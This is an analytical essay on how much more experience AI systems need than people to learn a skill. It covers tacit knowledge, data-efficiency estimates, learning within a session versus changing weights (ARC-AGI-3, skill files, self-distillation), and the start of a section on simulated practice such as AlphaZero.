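Some tacit knowledge is missing from text only because nobody has bothered to write it down. In *Talking about Machines* (1996), the anthropologist Julian Orr describes his study of Xerox photocopier technicians. The company's manuals specified which tests to run for each fault. This worked for problems Xerox had foreseen, but machines often failed in other ways. The technicians dealt with those failures partly by telling each other stories about difficult machines, over meals and while they worked. In one case, the official remedy for a recurring error did not work, so a technician and a more senior specialist swapped stories about similar faults until they found an explanation that fitted.

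In the 1990s, Xerox put some of this knowledge into a database called Eureka. Technicians who solved a problem that was not in the manuals could write a short tip, which experienced colleagues checked before others could use it. Each tip carried its author's name, so contributors got credit. Technicians used the database widely, and Xerox reported that it saved parts and labor.

Eureka is good evidence that much of what the technicians knew had simply not been written down. The manuals had failed because their writers lacked the technicians' experience, and a better-informed writer could have included many of the same fixes. However, the people who read the tips were already trained to repair photocopiers, so the database did not have to teach them how to recognize when a tip applied or how to carry it out. An AI company could collect similar tips in many trades, but it would need to persuade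 the people who know them to share them.

Scientific papers have similar omissions. The Nintil essay notes that a paper on gene therapy in mice did not specify what the animals ate beyond a "normal diet", or which anesthetic was used. One sentence could have described the diet. The essay also quotes a proposal from Collins's study of the sapphire measurements that scientists should report how difficult an experiment was, for example that it took 17 months and 165 attempts to get a result the first time, but now takes about seven. A reader who had failed ten times would then know whether to change the method or keep trying. This would be just as useful to an AI deciding how to spend its laboratory time.

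Nintil's broader proposal, presented as an untested hypothesis, is to speed up learning with large libraries of examples, each with enough context to show what the expert was dealing with. The Kalamang results make this more plausible, and an AI could work through a much larger library than any person.

### Which kinds of tacit knowledge text can reach

Text can in principle convey all relational tacit knowledge, which people could explain but have not, but someone has to write it down first. Collins and Thorne point out that people put more of this knowledge into writing as a science matures, but keep producing new knowledge of the same kind as they try new things. An AI that learned from published work would therefore be further behind at the frontier of a field than in its established parts. Collins and Thorne also expect machines to do well in sciences such as molecular biology, where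 researchers agree so thoroughly on their methods that much of the work is solving well-defined puzzles.

Text conveys only some collective tacit knowledge. A model can learn a lot about a community from what its members post to each other, but a reader who does not know the writers may misjudge what they mean, as Collins did with the emails. Collins and Thorne can imagine an AI joining a group of experts and learning from their conversation, as Collins did. They think it would also need something like an apprenticeship in physics as a whole, which Collins never had.

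Somatic tacit knowledge is the kind that text alone cannot supply. An AI that had read everything about surgery would still need to learn to perform it. But a book can tell a beginner how to hold an instrument, which mistakes to avoid and what a good result looks like, and this may save many failed attempts.

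## How much more experience does AI need than a person?

An AI will still need some practice, however much it learns from a field's books and records. The speed argument assumes that it needs no more practice than a person (r = 1), but present systems often seem to need far more. The most striking comparisons suggest a factor of thousands or even a million, though they mostly measure something other than r.

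### Two hundred million words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compares the number of words a person takes in with the number of tokens an AI model trains on. He supposes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or 32,000 in a 16-hour waking day. That is nearly 12 million a year, so an 18-year-old has taken in about 200 million. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is about 50,000 times the 18-year-old's word count, and 200 trillion is about a million times.

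Patel also compares how people and machines learn to drive. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's 16 years of experience with the physical world. Sixteen years of waking life is about 93,000 hours, so the companies would have needed roughly 100 million to a billion hours. If we counted only the 20 hours of practice, the ratio would be in the millions, so the answer depends heavily on how much earlier experience we count.

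The driving comparison probably exaggerates the gap. A self-driving car has to be much safer than a newly licensed teenager, including in rare situations that most drivers never encounter. Its network also has to fit on a computer in the car, and small networks generally need more data. Patel's comparison with robots seems fairer. A person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended work.

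### Does earlier experience explain the gap?

One objection is that people are not beginners, because evolution trained their brains for hundreds of millions of years. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the results of that training. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's weights take terabytes. The genome is even smaller than he says, since three billion base pairs at two bits each come to about 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain.

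This is a good reply to the idea that babies are born with something like trained weights. But a learning method takes up much less space than the knowledge it produces, and Patel himself thinks evolution probably found good settings and goals for the brain's learning. If so, evolution may still explain much of the gap, and an AI could close that part only if people or another AI found a comparably good learning method.

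A second objection is that people also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that this input would total tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would reduce the gap to between a hundredfold and ten-thousandfold. The raw signals from a child's eyes could even contain more data than the text a frontier model reads, though most of it is redundant because one moment looks much like the next. Patel replies that blind and deaf people lack much of this input but are just as intelligent. Deaf people who communicate by signing and reading also take in far fewer than 200 million words.

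That makes it unlikely that people owe their intelligence to how much they see. It is weaker evidence about physical experience in general, because blind and deaf children still move around, handle objects and find out what happens when they drop them. A model trained on text lacks that experience, which matters for hands-on skills.

The best evidence about prior knowledge comes from an experiment in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018). Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues designed a game in which the player must climb ladders, avoid spikes and an angry pink creature, and collect a key before reaching a door. They then changed how the game looked without changing the shortest route to the goal. A different group of 120 people played each version, knowing only that they should finish quickly and use the arrow keys.

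| Version of the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 |
| Ladders look normal but need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 |
| Textures hide which places a player can stand on or climb | 4.7 |
| Objects have misleading appearances, such as coins for spikes | 6.1 |
| Platforms and ladders all look different from each other | 7.6 |
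| Decoy blocks hide where the objects are | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden together | 20 |

In the last version, players died about 40 times on average, compared with three in the original, and moved around almost at random. Many said they could finish only by memorizing the route. Many others gave up, so the average time probably understates the difficulty. Players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves the character left.

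The most useful knowledge was very general. Hiding which things were objects slowed people more than hiding what the objects were. People rarely put into words that distinct objects are worth investigating, or that things that look alike tend to behave alike. Newcomers to any profession bring this sort of tacit knowledge without noticing.

The researchers also compared people with a reinforcement learning agent on a simpler game. People needed about 3,000 actions to finish it, or 6,500 when its appearance gave fewer clues. The agent needed about 4 million for either version, so the gap shrank from roughly 1,300 times to 600 times when people had fewer clues. Nobody ran the agent on the harder game, so we can't tell how much of the gap would remain if people had no visual clues.

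The agent started with no knowledge, while a modern language model has been trained on many descriptions of keys, doors and spikes. Newer game-playing agents such as EfficientZero and Dreamer, which practice in a learned simulation, also need far less play. The old ratio is a poor guide to how today's systems would perform, but the experiment is good evidence that a learner's starting knowledge can change the time it needs by a factor of ten or more.

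### Would a larger network need less data?

Larger networks usually learn more from the same data, and the human brain is very large. Patel estimates that it has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between brain cells, while current frontier models have roughly 5 trillion parameters, or weights. If a synapse does about as much as a parameter, perhaps AI companies could close the gap in how much experience is needed by building networks 20 times as big.

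Patel thinks they can't, because of a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues introduced it in 2022 after training more than 400 language models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen.
- N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and unlimited data.
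- A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results.

Suppose a company has divided its computing budget between a larger network and more data in the way that gives the lowest loss. We can work out how much data it would save by making the network infinitely large and keeping the loss the same:

1. The computing needed is proportional to N × D. At the best division, a 1% increase in N reduces the loss as much as a 1% increase in D, so αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The term for network size, A/N^α, is therefore β/α times the term for data, B/D^β.
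2. In an infinitely large network, the term for size disappears.
3. The data can then shrink from D to a smaller amount D′, until the data term has grown as large as the two terms were together. This gives B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β.
4. The saving is therefore D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, reduce the data needed by a factor of 8.5. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fit had stopped too early, and estimated α = 0.348 and β = 0.366 from the same experiments, which gives a factor of 7.1. With either estimate, a model that now needs 10 trillion tokens would still need more than a trillion, thousands of times a person's 200 million words.

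This is a strong argument against relying on size alone, but its strength depends on the model the company starts with. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, which Patel published in September 2026, says that frontier models use up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla law recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. At that extreme, a model has a tenth of the parameters recommended for its computing budget and ten times the data, so it has more to gain from a larger network. By the formula, enlarging the network would then cut the data needed by a factor of roughly 160 to 200. In the example of 10 trillion tokens, the AI would still need hundreds of times as much data as a person.

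The formula also treats network size and data as if they affected the loss independently. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) found that network size and data interact, and that the formula's errors are largest when one is very large compared with the other. The paper proposed a version that fits better, which raises the sum of the two terms to a power k. The same sum still determines the loss, so the derivation above still holds and only the fitted constants change. This correction alone therefore gives no reason to expect an enormous saving.

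Infinite size is also far outside the range of any experiment. The brain has about half a million synapses for every word a person takes in by adulthood. Besiroglu and colleagues found that five of the original models, which had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, already did worse than the formula predicted. Enlarging a network without changing how it learns may therefore save even less data than the calculation suggests.

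But changing how the network learns can help. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could do with unlimited computing but only 200 million tokens, which happens to be about the number of words in Patel's estimate for a person. When they simply repeated the data and enlarged the network, the model began to memorize its training text and predicted new text worse.

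They fixed this by penalizing large weights about 30 times as strongly as usual and averaging the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimated that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much data to match the best result their method could reach. In a test on mathematical text, an existing model trained with their methods on 4 billion tokens did better than one trained in the usual way on 73 billion. qlabs.sh's *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reports that a group of models trained on 100 million tokens matched a result that normally takes a billion.

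These experiments used small models, and the first figure depends on extrapolating to unlimited size. They still suggest that companies have done little to reduce their data use mainly because they had plenty of data, and that they could use much less by spending more on computing. But even with five to 20 times less data, a model would still need far more than a person's 200 million words.

### A first education and one more skill

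A model gets its initial education from trillions of tokens, compared with 200 million words for a person. The relative data need r measures how much more practice an AI needs than a person to learn one further skill after that education. A company trains its model on general text once, and every copy can use the result, so the AI does not have to read trillions of tokens again before it learns to repair photocopiers.

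Patel argues that even after general training, a model also needs far more teaching than an educated person to learn a new skill. He writes that it needs the equivalent of a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. His evidence is that AI companies buy specialized examples for nearly every skill they want their models to have. Data companies hire lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write market research, and specialists to turn old files into polished Word documents. According to Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models to train its AI.

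Patel says that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce examples, write grading criteria and explain their reasoning. In a common training method, the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might work through a textbook problem once or twice.

Models may need so many attempts partly because a pass-or-fail grade gives them at most one bit of information, as the first trial did in Harlow's monkey experiments. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that a model can learn about 3 bits from each token late in its training on text. At that rate, 10,000 tokens of text could supply 30,000 times as much information as a pass-or-fail grade on a 10,000-token attempt. People often learn more than one bit from a failure because they look back for the step that went wrong.

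Company spending on examples is only indirect evidence about r. Companies buy as much data as is profitable, which may be much more than a model needs to become competent, and they want the model to work reliably for millions of customers. Nobody has published a comparison of how many cases a model and a human trainee need to reach the same professional standard. The claim about a hundred professors is an impression, but the size of the market makes it hard to believe that current models learn new professional skills as efficiently as people.

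The need for repeated attempts is also a bigger obstacle in some fields than in others. A model can try to fix the same program 1,000 times at little cost, and 1,000 copies can do it at once. Patel accepts that AI companies can afford to train very inefficiently when a skill is common, because they can spread the cost over billions of uses. But a surgeon can't perform the same operation on the same patient 1,000 times, so a method that depends on repetition would need 1,000 patients or a very good simulator.

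Some skills seem to need few examples. With a grammar book in their context, language models translated Kalamang nearly as well as a person who had the same book. Learning from context can be much more efficient than changing a model's weights, at least when the material is text and resembles what the model already knows.

### Techniques that nobody has written about

An AI could learn a well-documented field quickly and still struggle with something new. In the Forethought essay, Davidson calls this the "paradigm tax". He expects that the first AI to match human researchers will need more data than they do, and will make up for it by having read more. Today's models know about the transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs that use it in different ways. If an AI invents something to replace the transformer, it will have no comparable material to learn from.

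Davidson thinks that writing up a new technique would help the AI less than people expect. A handful of papers would not show the technique in enough different situations, and text written by AI is often less useful for training than text written by people. An AI might therefore be as good as human researchers at using existing techniques but worse than them at using the ones it invented. To avoid this, it would have to generate many varied examples of the new technique or become better at learning from a few.

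AI would probably face the same problem as people who tried to build a TEA laser in its early days, when those who had succeeded had not written down which details mattered. Human researchers still face this problem too. Davidson points out that physicists understand general relativity far better now than Einstein did in 1917. AI's disadvantage is only the extra difficulty it would have compared with people.

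The size of this tax probably depends on how much the AI has to learn. GPT-5 coped better with small invented grammars than with large ones, and an AI might similarly pick up a small improvement to an existing technique easily but have much more trouble with a new way of building AI. Davidson expects the tax to slow progress without stopping it, since AI that learned more efficiently would no longer face it. He would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a rapid period of AI-driven progress, though he has no measurement of the tax to base this judgment on.

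### Is sample efficiency improving?

AI has improved very quickly in 2026, but most published measurements do not show whether it has become better at learning from limited data. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the loss of OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 onward after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses these figures to calculate that loss on a sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has fallen about seven times as fast since then, by about 0.156 a year.

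A model's loss can fall because the company trained a larger network, collected more text or chose the text better, so the fall alone doesn't show how much data the model used. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI solved problems that had held back its training for two years, then applied two years of research and unused computing power all at once. That would explain the sudden drop even if the way models learn had not improved much.

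Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's falling loss curve and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older, so most of the progress between them came from later training. Patel isn't sure that sample efficiency has improved much in the last few years, and thinks companies have mainly broadened and improved their data.

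Researchers often estimate how much less computing a model needs each year to reach a given level of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three such estimates, all of them a reduction by a factor of about three or four a year. These estimates measure computing rather than data, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most of the measured gain may come from better data.

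*Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined published methods for building and training models with public collections of text, both from 2019 to 2025. At the largest scale tested, the newest text cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and the newest methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. If network size and data shrink in equal proportion, a 3.7-fold saving in computing is only about a 1.9-fold saving in data over six years. The models were tiny, and some improvements in method help only at larger scales, so the 3.7-fold figure probably understates the progress in methods.

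Better-chosen text is of limited use to an AI entering a profession where nobody has collected good examples. The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Q Labs are more encouraging for such professions than the loss curves, because they kept the data fixed and improved how the models learned from it. They show that developers can make models several times more data-efficient, but they don't yet show that the same methods work for frontier models or for learning a job.

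### Estimates of r

No one has measured r for a whole profession. The ranges below are judgments about systems that learn the way present ones do, after their general training:

| Type of task | Plausible range for r | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New material that resembles the AI's training and is all in text | 0.5 to 5 | Translation from a grammar book |
| Unfamiliar work on a computer, with quick and clear results | 10 to 1,000 | The examples companies buy and the repeated attempts in training |
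| Judgment in fields with slow or unclear results | 1 to 1,000 | Almost none |
| Physical skills | 100 to 10,000 | Driving and robots |

The low end of the first range allows for an AI that has read so much about related subjects that it needs fewer examples than a person. The range for slow fields is wide because an AI might learn much of what it needs from old case records, or the records might leave out the details that mattered. The upper end for physical skills is based on evidence from driving and is probably too high, for the reasons given earlier, but no robot has come close to learning a wide variety of tasks as quickly as a person.

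An AI that meets the strict definition of human-level would have an r of about 1 for mental work. Davidson expects AI to reach or pass human sample efficiency after it has taken over AI research, through some combination of better training methods, learning within a session, synthetic data and new approaches. Such efficiency is possible, since the brain achieves it, but researchers may not find a way to match it soon. For the first AI that matches people at research, an r of about 1 to 100 seems reasonable for learning a new computer-based profession.

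The difference matters even for a very fast AI. At r = 100 and s = 100, a single copy would take 14 months to learn the 10,000-hour skill if it never had to wait, and more than 12 years if a person spent a tenth of their practice time waiting. A hundred copies could cut those times to four days and 45 days, but only if they could divide up the learning and someone could supply a hundred times as many cases as a person needs.

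## Can a model learn on the job and keep what it learns?

An AI that entered a new profession would get most of its practice on the job, so it would need to remember what it learned from one day to the next. Today's models often can't. Patel described the problem in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). When he drafted an article with a language model one passage at a time, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. It began to suggest good paragraphs after he rewrote those and showed it his versions, but it lost everything it had learned about his style when the session ended.

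Continual learning means that a model learns from experience after release and keeps what it learns without losing earlier skills. Developers can attempt this in several ways, which differ in how much of the experience the model retains.

### Why models learn faster in a session than in training

A language model computes a set of numbers for every token it reads and stores them for the rest of the session. It can use any of these numbers when it predicts the next token, so a single correction stays available in full detail. In training, each example only slightly changes weights that all the model's skills share. The changes have to be small to avoid damaging what the model has already learned, so it usually has to be trained on a lesson many times to retain it.

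In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel compares how much the two methods store, using Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights:

- In a session, the model's memory grows by about 320 kilobytes, or 2.6 million bits, with each token.
- The weights take 16 bits each, or 1.12 trillion bits in all. Meta trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, so the weights have room for only about 0.075 bits per token.
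- The session therefore stores about 35 million times as much per token.

That ratio compares only storage, and learning in a session isn't 35 million times as efficient. Seventeen bits are enough to pick out one token from Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000, so most of the 2.6 million bits must be redundant or describe how the token relates to the text before it. But the ratio does show why keeping a session takes so much storage. Llama's weights take up 140 gigabytes, and a session of about 430,000 tokens takes up another 140.

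At Patel's earlier estimate of 2,000 words an hour, a person would take in about 2.7 million tokens in six months of work (1,000 hours). Storing them this way would take roughly 850 gigabytes. Patel estimates that an hour of video is about a million tokens, so storing six months of watching people work would take about 320 terabytes. Newer designs store less per token, but each session still needs its own memory, whereas all users can share one set of weights.

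### Learning games without instructions

The best-known test of learning within a session is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 handmade, turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The games avoid language and outside knowledge, and nobody tells players the rules or the goal (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Players have to find out what each action does and what counts as winning, then apply what they have learned to harder levels.

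The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people playing for the first time. The Decoder explains that thinking doesn't count as an action and that the score squares the ratio, so an AI that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline earns a quarter of the credit. The test is unusually relevant to r because it measures experience instead of computing or time.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. The human score means that at least two of about ten testers beat each game, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored much lower, at 48% on the public games.

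The models of that spring had trouble learning from their successes. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes models that beat a level without learning the game, so they couldn't apply what had worked to the next level.

By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need much more exploration than people, even in games it solved. In November, GPT-6.2 reached 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 97.72%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

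For these games, r is about 0.5. That is far below the 10 to 1,000 suggested earlier for unfamiliar computer work, a range based mainly on how companies train skills into a model's weights. When a task is small enough to learn in one session, the best models now seem to need no more experience than a person.

However, good results on these games are weak evidence about whether a model could learn a skill that takes people 10,000 hours. The games are very small, and human testers attempted about nine of them in 90 minutes. The rules never change, and the player sees the result of each action immediately. AI companies also had months to train on similar puzzles, so the format may have been less new to the models than to the testers.

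### The saxophone argument

The easiest way to keep what a model has learned is to have it write notes for its next session. Patel thinks notes can't pass on a real skill. In the 2025 essay, he imagines a saxophone teacher who sends a student away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes, tries to play Charlie Parker and fails too. The teacher improves the notes for a third, but no student learns to play, however good the notes become.

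Patel had seen something similar with Claude Code, a programming assistant that summarizes long sessions to save memory. It sometimes undid an improvement he had worked hard to find with it, because the summary left out the reason for the change. People who tried to build a laser from an incomplete article had a similar problem.

ARC-AGI-3 provides a partial test of the argument. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. In another, it also keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next, and compresses older material when the session gets long. These are the scores that ARC Prize and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, report for the same models in both:

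| Model | Notes only | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Even in simple games, the models' notes left out much of what the models had worked out. OpenAI had found the same with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to work out the game again before every move in the official set-up. With these changes, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

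Better notes can recover some of the loss. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent from an open model that ran on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the ideas it had ruled out and programs worth reusing. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without training on the test games.

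The saxophone analogy is weaker for skills that can be written as programs, because a student who reads instructions still has to practice, while a computer can run a saved program correctly the first time. In a separate test where it could write code, GPT-6 Astra built a maze solver for one game, then added programs for fighting and for predicting where guards would move. If an AI can turn a skill into a program, it can pass on the whole skill in its notes. Patel's argument still applies to skills that nobody knows how to program, which include most of what this report calls tacit knowledge.

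### Skill files at work

Workplace agents often keep skill files, which are short written instructions that the agent looks up when they seem relevant to a task. *MetaClaw* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these helped an agent over 44 simulated workdays of editing files and answering questions about procedure. Whenever the agent failed, another language model examined the attempt and wrote a new instruction, such as to always back up a file before changing it. A fuller version also updated the agent's weights by reinforcement learning while the user was asleep, in a meeting or away from the keyboard.

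Kimi-K2.5, an open model, completed these shares of the file-editing tasks:

| Version | Complicated tasks | Tasks that mainly required following rules |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 2.0% | 18.2% |
| Skill files | 2.0% | 33.8% |
| Skill files and weight updates | 16.5% | 51.9% |

Skill files helped the agent follow rules but did not improve its success on complicated tasks. In one case, the files included instructions for writing the time in a log entry, but the agent still left out the required list of changes until its weights were updated. Patel would predict this pattern. However, GPT-5.2 completed 14.7% of the complicated tasks without any learning, so the weight updates may mostly have given a weaker model general competence that GPT-5.2 already had. Xia and colleagues also wrote the tasks themselves, and they warn that gains in real use may differ.

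A study of real people found much less difference between notes and weights. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, had agents work with 30 people, each of whom completed 20 tasks. Half the people wrote abstracts for research papers and half made charts. Some agents learned by writing notes and skill files, some by changing their weights, and some not at all. A language model scored each agent's first draft, before its user had given any feedback on that task, against criteria drawn from what the user went on to ask for:

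| Task and method | Without learning | With learning | After the user's corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts, notes | 81.7 | 85.4 | 89.5 |
| Abstracts, weights | 82.8 | 86.5 | 91.1 |
| Charts, notes | 77.0 | 86.9 | 95.0 |
| Charts, weights | 69.0 | 81.1 | 93.8 |

With either method, the agents closed about half the gap between their unaided drafts and the corrected versions. Notes probably did so well here because the agents could already write abstracts and draw charts. They only had to learn each person's preferences, and a preference is often easy to write down once someone has noticed it.

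The users could edit the agent's drafts, and the agent learned from the edits, so they did not have to put all of their preferences into words. When Wang and colleagues gave a note-writing agent only the users' messages, its score for charts rose from 66.4 to 68.0, compared with 75.6 when it could also learn from the users' edits and other actions. An AI could therefore acquire some tacit knowledge by watching experts correct its work.

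### Could a long enough session replace training?

Some researchers think models will not need to change their weights on the job. If new employees become productive after about six months, as companies say, an AI could perhaps keep that much experience in one very long session. Patel describes this view in his later essay, then argues against it.

The saxophone argument doesn't refute this view, because in a long session the same student keeps playing and remembers every attempt. The game results support the view, since models did best when they kept the most from earlier in the session.

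Memory is the obvious obstacle. An AI can save a complete written record of its work and search it when necessary, because six months of text takes up only about 12 megabytes. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors won the contest's prize for papers with a method of this kind, in which the model writes code to search a full history of what it saw and did. But to find something this way, the model needs some idea of what to look for. By contrast, an experienced doctor's sense that something is wrong with a patient comes from thousands of cases at once, and she may be unable to name any of them.

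Models also tend to get worse as sessions get longer. Dario Amodei told Patel that this can happen when a company trains a model on short sessions and then runs it on long ones. Patel takes this as a sign that skill at short tasks does not automatically carry over to long ones.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about an hour in March 2025, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months.

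Six months of work is about 37 times as long as 27 hours. If the trend continued, horizons would reach that length in about 19 months, or around the middle of 2028. This is only a rough bound on learning, because a model can finish a long programming task mostly with skills it already had, and METR's tasks largely involve software. But a model that can't work reliably for more than a few days is unlikely to learn a profession in a single session, however much memory it has.

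### Changing the weights without forgetting

Experience stored in the weights takes up no extra room and doesn't slow the model down. In the study by Wang and colleagues, agents that had changed their weights read 63% fewer tokens than the note-takers when writing abstracts and 88% fewer when making charts.

New learning can damage old skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It happens because the same weights serve many purposes. An update that makes a model better at filling in insurance forms also slightly changes how it writes poetry, and the training doesn't measure whether the poetry gets worse. In the translation experiments described earlier, ordinary training on some languages made a model much worse at others. The forgetting was milder in MetaClaw, where Kimi-K2.5 became slightly worse at multiple-choice questions as the updates made it better at editing files.

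Developers can reduce the damage to earlier skills by mixing old examples into the new training, or by penalizing changes to the weights those skills depend on most. Wang and colleagues and Xia and colleagues both used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. Removing the additional weights restores the old model, but they can still interfere with other skills while in use. Notes and longer sessions avoid this interference because they don't change the weights, but the model loses recent experience when a summary omits it or the session ends.

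A second difficulty is that one person's work supplies very little data by the standards of training. Patel points out that the programming tool Cursor updates a model from live use, but the model learns only which suggested edits people accept, and it draws on more than 400 million requests a day to do so. He wrote that nobody had yet shown models learning different things for different users this way.

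Wang and colleagues have now done so on a small scale. They trained the model to make the version the user finally accepted more likely than the agent's first draft. To get more training data from 20 tasks, they had the model write extra drafts and used those as further examples of what to avoid. The resulting agents also did about five points better on 30 new tasks of the same kind. Twenty tasks is very little training data by the usual standards, although the agents only had to adjust skills they already had.

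### Training a model to match its experienced self

Patel's preferred way of moving experience into the weights is on-policy self-distillation. It uses two versions of the same model. The teacher has the whole session in its context, and the student is the plain model without it:

1. The student attempts a task in its own way.
2. At each token, the developer compares the student's predictions with those the teacher would make at the same point.
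3. Training adjusts the student's weights to bring its predictions closer to the teacher's.
4. After many attempts, the student acts much as the teacher would, without needing the session in its context.

In symbols, training tries to minimize the average over the student's attempts of:

D₁ + D₂ + … + D_n, where D_t = D( p(· | x, y_<t), p(· | c, x, y_<t) )

Here x is the task, c is the experience from the session, and y_<t is the student's output before token t. The function D measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are.

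Suppose an editor tells the model during a session to write "percent" instead of "%". Where the word comes up, the teacher might give "percent" a probability of 95% and the student 40%, so training changes the student's prediction there. Almost everywhere else their predictions already match, so training changes little. Patel therefore expects the method to cause less forgetting than training on a transcript of the session, which would push the model to memorize everything that happened, including the parts that don't matter.

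The method also provides more feedback per attempt than reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail grade. An attempt of 10,000 tokens provides 10,000 comparisons instead of one grade. Nobody has to check the final result either, which would be a large advantage in professions where results are slow or hard to judge.

One known flaw is that an early mistake by the student puts the rest of its attempt on a path the teacher would never have taken, which makes the comparisons less useful. Patel mentions a fix in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onward. A more basic limit is that the student can learn only what the teacher understood. If the model drew the wrong lesson from a session, as the spring's models often did in ARC-AGI-3, distillation would make the error permanent.

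Patel gives no figures for how well the method works on real jobs. He has also suggested that models could practice new skills in simulations they build themselves (see the next section).

### Which view do the 2026 results favor?

The results on notes mostly support Patel. Models that kept only notes did much worse at games than the same models with their reasoning intact, and skill files alone did not help Kimi-K2.5 finish complicated work. Notes did as well as weight changes only when the agents were learning preferences. Patel's argument is weaker if he means that AI can't learn much without changing its weights. The best models can now learn small, unfamiliar tasks within a session from less experience than people need. He wrote the saxophone argument more than a year before models could do this.

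Nobody has tested either view on months of work in one profession. A mixture seems most likely, in which models learn quickly in a session and their developers train the lasting part into the weights. Xia and colleagues note that an agent can write a skill within seconds of a failure, while a weight update takes minutes to hours once enough attempts have accumulated. Neither delay would add much to a learning period of several weeks.

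In a comment on Patel's 2025 essay, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that people learn on the job mostly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to what reinforcement learning does. He thought AI was worse than people at judging its own work and learned less from each result, but that both were differences of degree and were already shrinking. The experiment with 20 tasks per person fits this view better than it fits the idea that weight changes always require millions of examples.

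How the agents stored their experience may matter less than what they had to learn. In the abstract-writing tasks, Wang and colleagues found that agents that kept notes learned much the same things as agents whose weights were changed. The agents absorbed more than 70% of what their users taught them about terminology and the conventions of form, but only 42% to 43% of what they were taught about how to frame a problem and which details suited a particular paper. These parts of writing depend most on judgment, and the agents had seen only 20 examples from each person.

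## Can simulated practice replace practice in the world?

An AI that gets only a few real cases to work on could do the rest of its practice on simulated ones. The strongest evidence for this comes from board games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go. It began by making random moves and learned only by playing against itself. After four hours of training, it played chess better than Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion.

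### Why AlphaZero learned so quickly

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and estimates which moves are worth considering and which side will probably win. Before each move in training, the program used the network to explore 800 possible continuations. When a game ended, training adjusted the network to better predict the result and the moves the searches had favored. The improved network made later searches better.

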